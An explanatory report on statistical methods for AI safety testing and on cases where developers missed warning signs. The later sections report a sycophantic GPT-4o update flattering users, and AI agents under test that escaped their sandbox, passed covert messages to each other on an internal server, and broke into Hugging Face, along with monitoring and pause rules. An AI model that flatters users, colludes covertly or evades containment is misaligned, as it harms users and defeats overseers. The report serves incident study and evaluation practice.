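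Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 about dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes tried, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor in the thousands on average. Those misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance.

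Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, because a computer can calculate that without repeated sampling. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of prompts as the test contains, and attackers have good reason to send different ones. The researchers extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model may handle billions of requests.

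### What 300 clean runs show

If a prompt produces no harmful answers in *n* independent tries, the failure rate could still be above zero. The chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a prompt produces no harmful answers in *n* runs, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 100 harmful answers if 10,000 people send the prompt. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 clean runs.

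The bound applies to the model and settings the team tested, and it assumes that the runs are independent. If the software reuses the same seed, 300 runs may provide little more information than one. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If the judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%.

It also matters whether the 300 runs used one prompt or many. If a team runs 300 different prompts once each and all of them pass, the average failure rate across those prompts is below about 1%, but one of them could still fail 95% of the time and have passed by luck.

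The team must also decide on the number of runs in advance and report all of them. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of containing no harmful answers. A team that runs up to ten batches and reports only a clean one has about a 40% chance of finding one. Discarding even one failure changes the result, because one harmful answer in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

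## How to tell a real safety regression from noise

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 200 harmful prompts, collecting one answer per prompt from each version. The old version, which is already in use, gives 6 harmful answers (3%), and the new one gives 10 (5%). Assume for now that the judge labelled every answer correctly. The new version may be more harmful, or the difference may be due to chance, and the developer has to decide whether to release it.

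### How much of the gap chance could explain

The standard error of a measured rate is roughly how far it tends to land from the true rate by chance. If a version fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent prompts, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]. For the difference between two versions, the squares of the two standard errors add up, which gives

√[(0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95)/200] ≈ 0.0196,

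or about 2 percentage points. The measured gap is also 2 points, so it is no larger than a typical chance difference. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 1.8 points better to 5.8 points worse. If both versions had a true failure rate of 4%, a gap of at least 2 points would still appear in more than a third of comparisons. The team cannot tell from this result whether the model has got worse.

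Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, noted that AI developers usually printed the best score in bold, often without testing whether the lead was statistically significant. He recommended printing the number of questions and the standard error next to every score so that readers could test this themselves.

The same formula shows how many prompts the team would need. A conventional test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to do so 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Therefore

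0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.0766/*n*), so *n* = 2.8² × 0.0766/0.02² ≈ 1,500.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 5%, the team needs about 1,500 independent prompts for each version. This chance is called the power of the test. With 200 prompts for each version, the power is only about 17%, and the true failure rate would have to reach almost 10% for the power to be 80%.

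A non-significant result doesn't rule out a regression. A manager may be reassured to hear that the rise from 3% to 5% is not significant, but the test would probably have missed a real increase in harmfulness of that size.

### Making the developer show that the model is no worse

A significance test starts by assuming that the two versions are equally harmful, and a small suite rarely gives enough evidence to reject that assumption. If a release gate blocks only statistically significant regressions, a developer can pass it more easily by testing less.

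A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The starting assumption is that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin, and the developer has to show otherwise. Medical researchers use such tests when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take than the standard one and only has to be about as effective.

Suppose the team will accept a rise of less than 1 point in the rate of harmful answers. The new version passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the rise is below 1 point. With a one-sided 95% limit and a standard error of 1.96 points, the upper end is 2 + 1.645 × 1.96, or about 5.2 points, so the new version fails. It would have failed even with 6 harmful answers, the same as the old version, because the upper end would still have been 2.8 points. If both versions truly give harmful answers 3% of the time, the team needs about 3,600 prompts per version for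 an 80% chance of passing. If the team accepted a rise of less than 2 points, about 900 would be enough.

The team has to set the margin by judgment, because it cannot be derived from statistics. A rise of 1 point may be tolerable for rude jokes but unacceptable for instructions on making a weapon. The team should choose the margin before it sees the results, since afterward it will be tempted to pick one that the new version meets.

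If a test allows each release's failure rate to be up to 1 percentage point higher than the last one's, five releases could raise the rate from 3% to 8% without any of them failing the test. Comparing every release with a fixed reference prevents this.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar rule in its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers that sign the code can skip some of the required work, including independent external evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". These benchmarks measure dangerous abilities, so a lower score is safer. The developer must also allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

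The passage gives no figure for either margin, but it seems to put the burden on the developer, because a noisier benchmark requires a wider safety margin. The code also limits gradual decline. A reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, so a model excused from part of it apparently cannot become the reference for the next model.

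### Why ten answers to one prompt are not ten tests

Writing 1,500 good prompts is hard, so a team may prefer to run its existing 200 prompts ten times each. Suppose it does this for both versions and again gets failure rates of 3% and 5%. If it treats the 2,000 answers per version as independent, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.6 points. A 2-point gap would then occur by chance in only about one in 800 comparisons, so the regression would look certain.

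However, a prompt that has obtained one harmful answer is more likely than other prompts to obtain another, so each further answer adds less information than a new prompt would. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the answers to one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if every prompt always gets the same label. With *m* answers per prompt, the variance (the square of the standard error) is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

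1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The 1 is the answer's own variance, and each of the other *m* − 1 answers to the same prompt adds a share ρ. If ρ is 0.6, the design effect for ten answers is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 2,000 answers give about as much precision as 310 independent ones. The standard error is then 1.6 points instead of 0.6, and a gap of 2 points would occur by chance in about one comparison in five. Even with 1,000 answers per prompt, the 200 prompts would give no more precision than 200/0.6, or about 333, independent answers.

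The value of 0.6 is an assumption, so a team should estimate ρ from its own repeated answers. In the earlier example of two suites that both averaged 5%, ρ is 0 for the suite whose 100 prompts all fail equally often and about 0.47 for the suite where 10 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary by the US standards agency, describes a similar contrast in real data. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about whether arguments were logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their performance varied more from question to question. So a team can't tell from the average score alone how much it will learn from repeating each prompt.

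Different prompts can also be related. In Miller's data on Anthropic models, accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The test was therefore only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. A jailbreak suite that repeats each request in ten languages or with ten attacks probably has the same problem.

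Software can make the correction easy, but someone still has to specify which results belong together. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a free program for these calculations, attributes Miller's threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question, though his figure came from different questions about the same passage. The correction is the same in both cases, but a team that groups only repeated answers would miss the effect of related prompts.

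Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the team wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes 0 or 1, so repeated answers to the same question no longer vary. But the differences between questions grow, which triples the part of the variance that repetition cannot remove.

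### Comparing both versions on the same prompts

Some prompts are more likely than others to get a harmful answer from any model. If two versions of a model answer different prompts, one may do worse just because it received harder ones. The team can remove this source of noise by giving both versions the same prompts and analysing the difference prompt by prompt. Miller calls this a "free" improvement because it requires no extra answers.

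In the original run of 200 prompts, suppose that 4 prompts failed in both versions, 2 failed only in the old version and 6 failed only in the new one. The standard error of the difference depends on the share of prompts whose result changed, which was 8 out of 200, or 4%:

√[(0.04 − 0.02²)/200] ≈ 0.014.

That is 1.4 points instead of 2. The result is still inconclusive. If the versions were equally harmful, each of the eight changed prompts would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur about 29% of the time.

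Pairing helps much more when the team also repeats each prompt. The table assumes that ρ is 0.6 and that the two versions tend to fail on the same prompts as much as they do in this example.

| Design | Standard error with 200 prompts | Power with 200 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, one answer each | 2.0 points | 17% | 1,500 |
| Different prompts, ten answers each | 1.6 points | 25% | 960 |
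| Same prompts, one answer each | 1.4 points | 30% | 780 |
| Same prompts, ten answers each | 0.8 points | 73% | 240 |

Repetition averages out the randomness in individual answers, and pairing cancels the differences in difficulty between prompts. The developer in this example can therefore send each of its 200 existing prompts to both versions ten times, instead of needing 1,300 new ones, and have nearly a three-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 5%. Pairing will help less if the new version fails on very different prompts from the old one.

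If the paired rates were again 3% and 5%, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would be about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the team could conclude that the new version was worse. This interval treats the 200 prompts as a sample of similar requests that users might send. For those 200 prompts alone, the interval is narrower, from 1.2 to 2.8 points, because the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty.

NIST calls these two measures generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, and points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A release decision normally concerns the wider group of requests that generalized accuracy covers, because users will send prompts that aren't in the suite. Benchmark accuracy is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a change affected the prompts in the suite. NIST also demonstrates a method that estimates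 each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. This often gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions about the data.

### Twenty categories and twenty chances of a false alarm

The overall rate can hide a serious change in one type of harm, so teams also look at categories such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. Suppose the suite has 20 categories, and the test for each one wrongly reports a regression 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

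1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Nearly two-thirds of harmless releases would then trigger an alarm somewhere, often enough to teach people to ignore a single bad category.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each category then has to meet a 0.25% threshold, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. But the stricter threshold also makes real regressions easier to miss. A test that would have detected a regression 80% of the time now detects it 37% of the time, and the team would need more than twice as many prompts in each category to return to 80%.

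Teams can instead retest any flagged category on fresh prompts and block the release only if the second test also shows a regression. A category that hasn't regressed will fail both tests by chance only 0.25% of the time, so the false alarm rate across all 20 categories is again about 5%. If each test has 80% power, the pair detects 64% of real regressions, compared with 37% under the Bonferroni correction. This adds little testing, because on average only one of the 20 categories raises a false alarm in the first test.

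A team can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. The usual method, Benjamini-Hochberg, ranks the categories by how strong the evidence of a regression is. With 20 categories and a limit of 10%, the team compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.5%, the second smallest with 1%, the third with 1.5%, and so on. The team flags the lowest-ranked category that meets its threshold and every category above it. This suits a list that people will review, because it limits the share of flags expected to waste their time.

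None of these corrections accounts for how harmful a missed regression would be. A team could reasonably correct the tests for minor categories and leave the test for weapons uncorrected, accepting more false alarms there. It should decide this before seeing the results, because otherwise someone could choose a correction that makes an unwelcome result no longer significant.

Comparisons between many models have the same problem. *evalci* reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

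### Rerunning by a fixed rule

When the new version fails 10 prompts, a team will naturally rerun those 10. If ρ is 0.6, a prompt that has failed once will fail again about 62% of the time (0.05 + 0.6 × 0.95), so about six of the ten will fail the second time. If the team counts the other four as flukes, the measured failure rate drops from 5% to about 3%, the same as the old version's. The apparent regression disappears although the model hasn't changed, because the team reran only the failures and not the 190 passes, some of which could have failed on a second run.

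Rerunning the whole suite until it passes hides regressions, and repeatedly checking for a difference produces false alarms. Suppose the team adds prompts in five equal batches, runs a 5% significance test on all the data so far after each batch, and stops as soon as it finds a difference. Even if the two versions are equally harmful, the team will report a difference about 14% of the time.

Sequential testing lets a team check results as they arrive without these distortions. Before the test starts, the team decides what evidence will end it, and the team keeps every result. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares how well two possible failure rates explain the results so far.

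Suppose the team considers a 3% rate of harmful answers acceptable and a 5% rate unacceptable. The team starts with a score of 1. A harmful answer is 5/3 times as likely under the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by about 1.67. A safe answer is slightly less likely under the higher rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98. The team blocks the release if the score reaches 16 and accepts the model if the score falls to 0.21. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of blocking a model that fails 3% of the time and a 20% chance of accepting one that fails 5% of the time.

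After 10 harmful answers in 200, the score is about 3.2. This favours the higher rate but is well below 16, so the team keeps testing with new prompts. If 5% of those also produce harmful answers, the score will reach 16 after about 480 prompts in total.

The test needs about 330 prompts on average if the true rate is 5% and about 275 if it is 3%. A test with a fixed number of prompts and the same error rates would need about 540. Some sequential tests run much longer than average, so the team should set a maximum and decide beforehand what happens if the test reaches it. For a dangerous kind of failure, blocking the release is the safer default. The method assumes independent prompts, so counting ten answers to each prompt as independent results would push the score to a limit far too quickly.

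### What official guidance asks for

The EU code requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate in the test setting. The code lists ways to show this, including using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, and rerunning evaluations several times under different conditions. External validity means the results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, which a developer might show by having an independent group repeat the work.

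Developers can choose among these examples of acceptable evidence, and the definitions set no minimum sample size or statistical power. Under the code, however, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and there should be enough computing power to allow reruns. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

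NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft voluntary guidance in January 2026 and invited comments. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) said the draft correctly identified two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. But the draft treated the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and the researchers wanted several runs to be a basic requirement.

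In a study of 14 models, researchers ran each task five times. Repeated runs show whether an agent always fails the same tasks. Such an agent is easier to repair than one that fails different tasks each time. The researchers also asked for reports on the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, because an average gives a badly formatted answer the same weight as a deleted database.

The most detailed of these documents is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for independent evaluators. The network has ten members, including the EU, Japan, the UK and the US. The document recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of questions, running each question several times, and reporting standard errors or confidence intervals. It also supports preregistration, in which evaluators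 write down and approve their methods before they test the model.

The network tells evaluators not to adjust a test using the questions they use for the final score. For the same reason, developers who train the new version to refuse the ten prompts it failed should check the fix on different prompts.

However, the document explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A safety team can borrow its methods, but the document doesn't cover how large a regression is acceptable or what to do when a jailbreak test fails.

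### When one harmful answer is enough

Suppose one of the new version's ten harmful answers contains instructions for a weapon that could kill many people. Experts confirm that the instructions would work, and the model produced them at the settings users will have. The team doesn't need a significance test before it blocks the release.

A significance test is used to judge whether chance could explain the difference between two rates. But if the requirement is that the model must never give users certain instructions, a single verified example of it doing so shows that it doesn't meet the requirement, even if the difference in rates isn't significant.

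Even if unsafe answers are rare, some users will probably get one. One unsafe answer in 200 responses gives a 95% confidence interval for the rate of about 0.013% to 2.8%. At the lower end, 100,000 similar requests would still produce about 13 of them.

The old version may be just as likely to give the instructions. In that case the new version isn't a regression, but both versions are unsafe, and the developer should consider restricting the old one as well. "No worse than before" is a reasonable standard for minor harms, where some failures are tolerable, but not for an answer that should never appear.

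The team should define these catastrophic categories before testing begins and decide who can confirm that an answer belongs in one. If it waits until a launch is at stake, people may be tempted to decide that the answer wasn't so dangerous.

### What to do when the gate fails

For other failures, the team can use the following procedure. It applies to each harmful answer that helped to block the release.

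1. Save the answer and the settings before rerunning anything. The International Network recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, the judge's records, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, and settings such as the temperature and prompt template. It also advises labelling each run as a trial, a development run or a final test. With these labels, nobody can later present the best of several runs as the only one.

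2. Check the judge and the test conditions. A person who doesn't know the judge's label should read the saved answer and decide whether it is harmful. Someone should also confirm that the system prompt was in place and the model was running normally, since the network warns that a faulty chat template or a change at the provider can alter a model's behaviour. If the answer is catastrophic and both checks confirm it, the team blocks the release at this point.

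3. Repeat the prompt on both versions a number of times fixed in advance. The number should depend on the lowest failure rate that the team would act on. If that rate is 5%, 60 runs have about a 95% chance of producing at least one more failure. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, but only to identify the model's most common response, which can be a refusal even if the model often complies.

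4. Estimate the failure rate from the new runs, leaving out the failure that started the investigation. The team chose this prompt because it had failed, so including that result would make the rate look too high. If the new version fails 5 of the 60 runs, its estimated rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 18%. If the old version has no failures in 60 runs, its rate is probably below 5%. The prompt's own rate shows whether the failure needs a repair. To find out whether the model as a whole has become worse, the team still has to compare both versions on the complete suite.

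5. Record who dismissed the failure and why. "Flaky" is not a sufficient reason, because it doesn't say whether the judge made a mistake, the test environment broke or the model gives harmful answers only occasionally. The record should state which of these happened and what evidence supports it. A second reviewer can then re-examine a random sample of dismissed failures without seeing the first decision. If 5 out of 50 turn out to be genuine, the team knows that it wrongly dismisses about one failure in every ten that it sets aside, and can look for what those five had in common.

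## Cases in which AI developers missed or discounted warning signals

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of four episodes in which someone noticed a problem well before the company addressed it. Staff had to decide whether a doubtful signal was worth acting on, as reviewers do with a flaky test, although none of the episodes involved reviewers dismissing a jailbreak test as flaky.

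A warning can fail in three ways. Noise can make it indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Somebody can overrule it because other evidence looks better. Or it can reach only people who have no power to act and don't pass it on. More precise tests help when noise is the problem, but they don't help when a manager has already read the warning and set it aside.

The companies wrote most of these accounts themselves. Dismissed warnings that led to no visible failure go unreported, so we can't tell from these four cases how often developers dismiss warnings.

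### Anthropic's intermittent bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was giving worse answers. The complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs:

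- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. An English answer could suddenly contain a Thai word.
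- New code for choosing the next token, released at about the same time, exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the hardware. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

These faults gave users worse answers, but the postmortem doesn't describe any dangerous ones. A safety fault that affected 0.8% of requests, such as a server that left out the system prompt, would be just as hard to spot.

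Suppose the model normally gets 80% of benchmark questions right, and every misrouted request gets a wrong answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls to 79.4%. By the power formula given earlier, a team would need about 62,000 questions before and after the change for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls to about 67%, and 180 questions in each period are enough. The real drop was probably smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic gives this recovery as one reason its evaluations missed the problem.

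The average understated how obvious the fault was to some users. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next message, while other users had no trouble. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Their complaints contradicted those of other users, although all of them may have been accurate.

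Several other things delayed the diagnosis. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the compiler bug could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's server change, which had seemed routine.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had also been masking the compiler bug.

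Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". This is the clearest of the four cases of noise hiding a signal, though the users' complaints were noisy as well as the test scores. The company began deploying fixes on 2 September, about four weeks after the first complaints. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and added a check for unexpected characters.

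Anthropic also promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. This matters more than the number of questions in a benchmark, because a benchmark run on a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error.

### Claude Code in 2026

Another series of complaints, this time about Claude Code, began in early March 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes. The problems were also failures of quality rather than safety.

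| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much faster answers |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing at first |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Nothing before release, then a 3% drop on one test |

This part of the case is closer to an overruled signal than a hidden one. Anthropic's tests had found that the 4 March change made results slightly worse, but the company accepted this because, before the change, the model had sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after about a month it reversed the change.

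The bug of 26 March was much harder to find. Anthropic had meant the software to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trials by staff.

Two unrelated experiments made the problem harder for staff to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Failing to reproduce a complaint on a different set-up is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, as is a flaky test passing when run alone.

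Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of a regression from the instruction to keep answers short. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company immediately withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic did not publish the number of questions in that evaluation or say how many others it ran. If it ran 20, one drop of that size could easily be due to chance. Acting on the drop was still sensible, because deleting a sentence from a prompt takes little effort and is easy to reverse. A team can reasonably require less evidence for such a fix than for abandoning a model that took months to train.

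Both postmortems describe the early complaints as hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, even though Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the first. But the earlier bugs were in the servers that ran the model, while the 2026 changes affected the software around it. Customers who used the models directly, without Claude Code or related products, were unaffected, so tests of the model alone could have found nothing wrong.

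This was mostly another case of noise hiding a signal. Anthropic said that users who sent in specific, reproducible examples helped it find the causes. It decided to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to roll out more gradually any change that might make the model less capable.

### OpenAI's testers and the flattering model

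On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

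OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the main source for what happened before the launch. The update had done well in the company's offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small number of users trying a new version with those of other users. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch had said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

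OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called this decision "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

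OpenAI let favourable automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh its testers' judgment, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought was the biggest mistake. These metrics were a poor guide because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests used the same kind of rating. The training therefore pushed the model towards answers that would score well in the tests.

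A bigger trial would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but it would not have shown whether the model was telling them what they wanted to hear. Similarly, running a biased judge more times makes the result more precise without correcting the bias.

OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. The testers therefore had no failed test to cite. In hands-on testing, they were mostly concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

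In OpenAI's defence, the testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and its account omits how often testers had felt uneasy about a version that turned out well. If they had doubts about nearly every update, those doubts would be a poor predictor of real problems, and ignoring them would look more reasonable.

Even so, OpenAI had options besides launching the update or holding it back. It could have asked the testers for examples and turned them into a test, for instance by writing 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea and comparing how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. A few days' delay would have been reasonable for an update that was about to reach hundreds of millions of people.

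Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. Blocking launches on testers' impressions gives testers more power, but it will also produce some false alarms. If managers come to see most objections as groundless, they may start to overrule them again. Recording every objection and whether it proved right would help.

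### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but for weeks they had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant for software packages. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists several occasions when staff saw part of what was happening.

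| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and also saw forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
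| 5 July | After the package server went down, responders found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it | Staff took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity linked to the package server | Staff began to stop the evaluations about five and a half hours later |

The main intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, more than six weeks after the internal team's observation and two weeks after the June alert.

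The May observation is the clearest example of a warning that didn't reach anyone able to act on it. WIRED quoted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, as writing of the early July response that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why staff who knew about the message board had not told him or other security leaders, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

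The June alert reached people who could advise on stopping the evaluation. They investigated it and correctly traced it to the agents, so they did not mistake it for a false alarm. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. OpenAI's report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue.

Staff may have assumed that harmless activity had triggered the alert, because scanning a network looks like normal behaviour in a test of hacking skills. This would explain a relaxed response to the scan, but less easily a relaxed response to the rest of what the responders found. On the published facts, the June alert was overruled. Blaming alert fatigue would be a guess without knowing how many other alarms the staff had been handling.

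On 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem as a serious security incident. Over two days, it blocked the weakness that had given the agents control of the server and reported the flaw to the software's maker. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

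The leaders had repaired a server without knowing that agents had been working together and sharing ways around the restrictions. The internal team had seen some of this in May, and the June responders had seen more. If those observations had been in the incident file on 5 July, the leaders would have had good reason to ask whether the agents would look for another weakness.

OpenAI did not immediately connect the intrusion to its own agents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert the previous day. This was about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

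OpenAI's report concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An earlier response might not have been enough by itself, since the agents found a new route within days of the July repairs. Keeping the evaluations closed until staff understood the message board would have been much more likely to prevent the intrusion.

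There may have been more warnings than OpenAI's report describes. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later told Reuters that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to its servers as early as 13 May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reports that other researchers thought the activity resembled a search for ways in, though they had no evidence that it succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity. A safety researcher called the episode a "clear warning sign", but OpenAI seems to have missed it at the time rather than noticed and dismissed it.

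### The 30-minute rule

After the intrusion, OpenAI expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. The company is also developing a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and clearer rules about which behaviour staff must report and who can order a pause.

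The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof, as a non-inferiority test does for a new model. In June, staff continued the evaluation because they saw no need to stop it. If the same findings had triggered a severe alert under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because they had already established that the alarm was real.

The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common. Suppose the monitors check a million runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert on one in 50,000. Staff would get 20 false pages a day, each with a half-hour deadline and the risk of interrupting a colleague's work. Under that pressure, they could easily start treating "probably false" as conclusive.

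OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitors' developers had never seen.

Outsiders have had little chance to examine how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, but Forlini reports that it covered only 7 to 13 July. That leaves out the observation in May, the June alert and the decisions of 5 and 6 July. METR has since argued that independent investigators need much wider access after such incidents, including interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.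 Transcripts can help explain what the agents did, but investigators would probably have to ask the on-call staff why they let the evaluation continue on 27 June.
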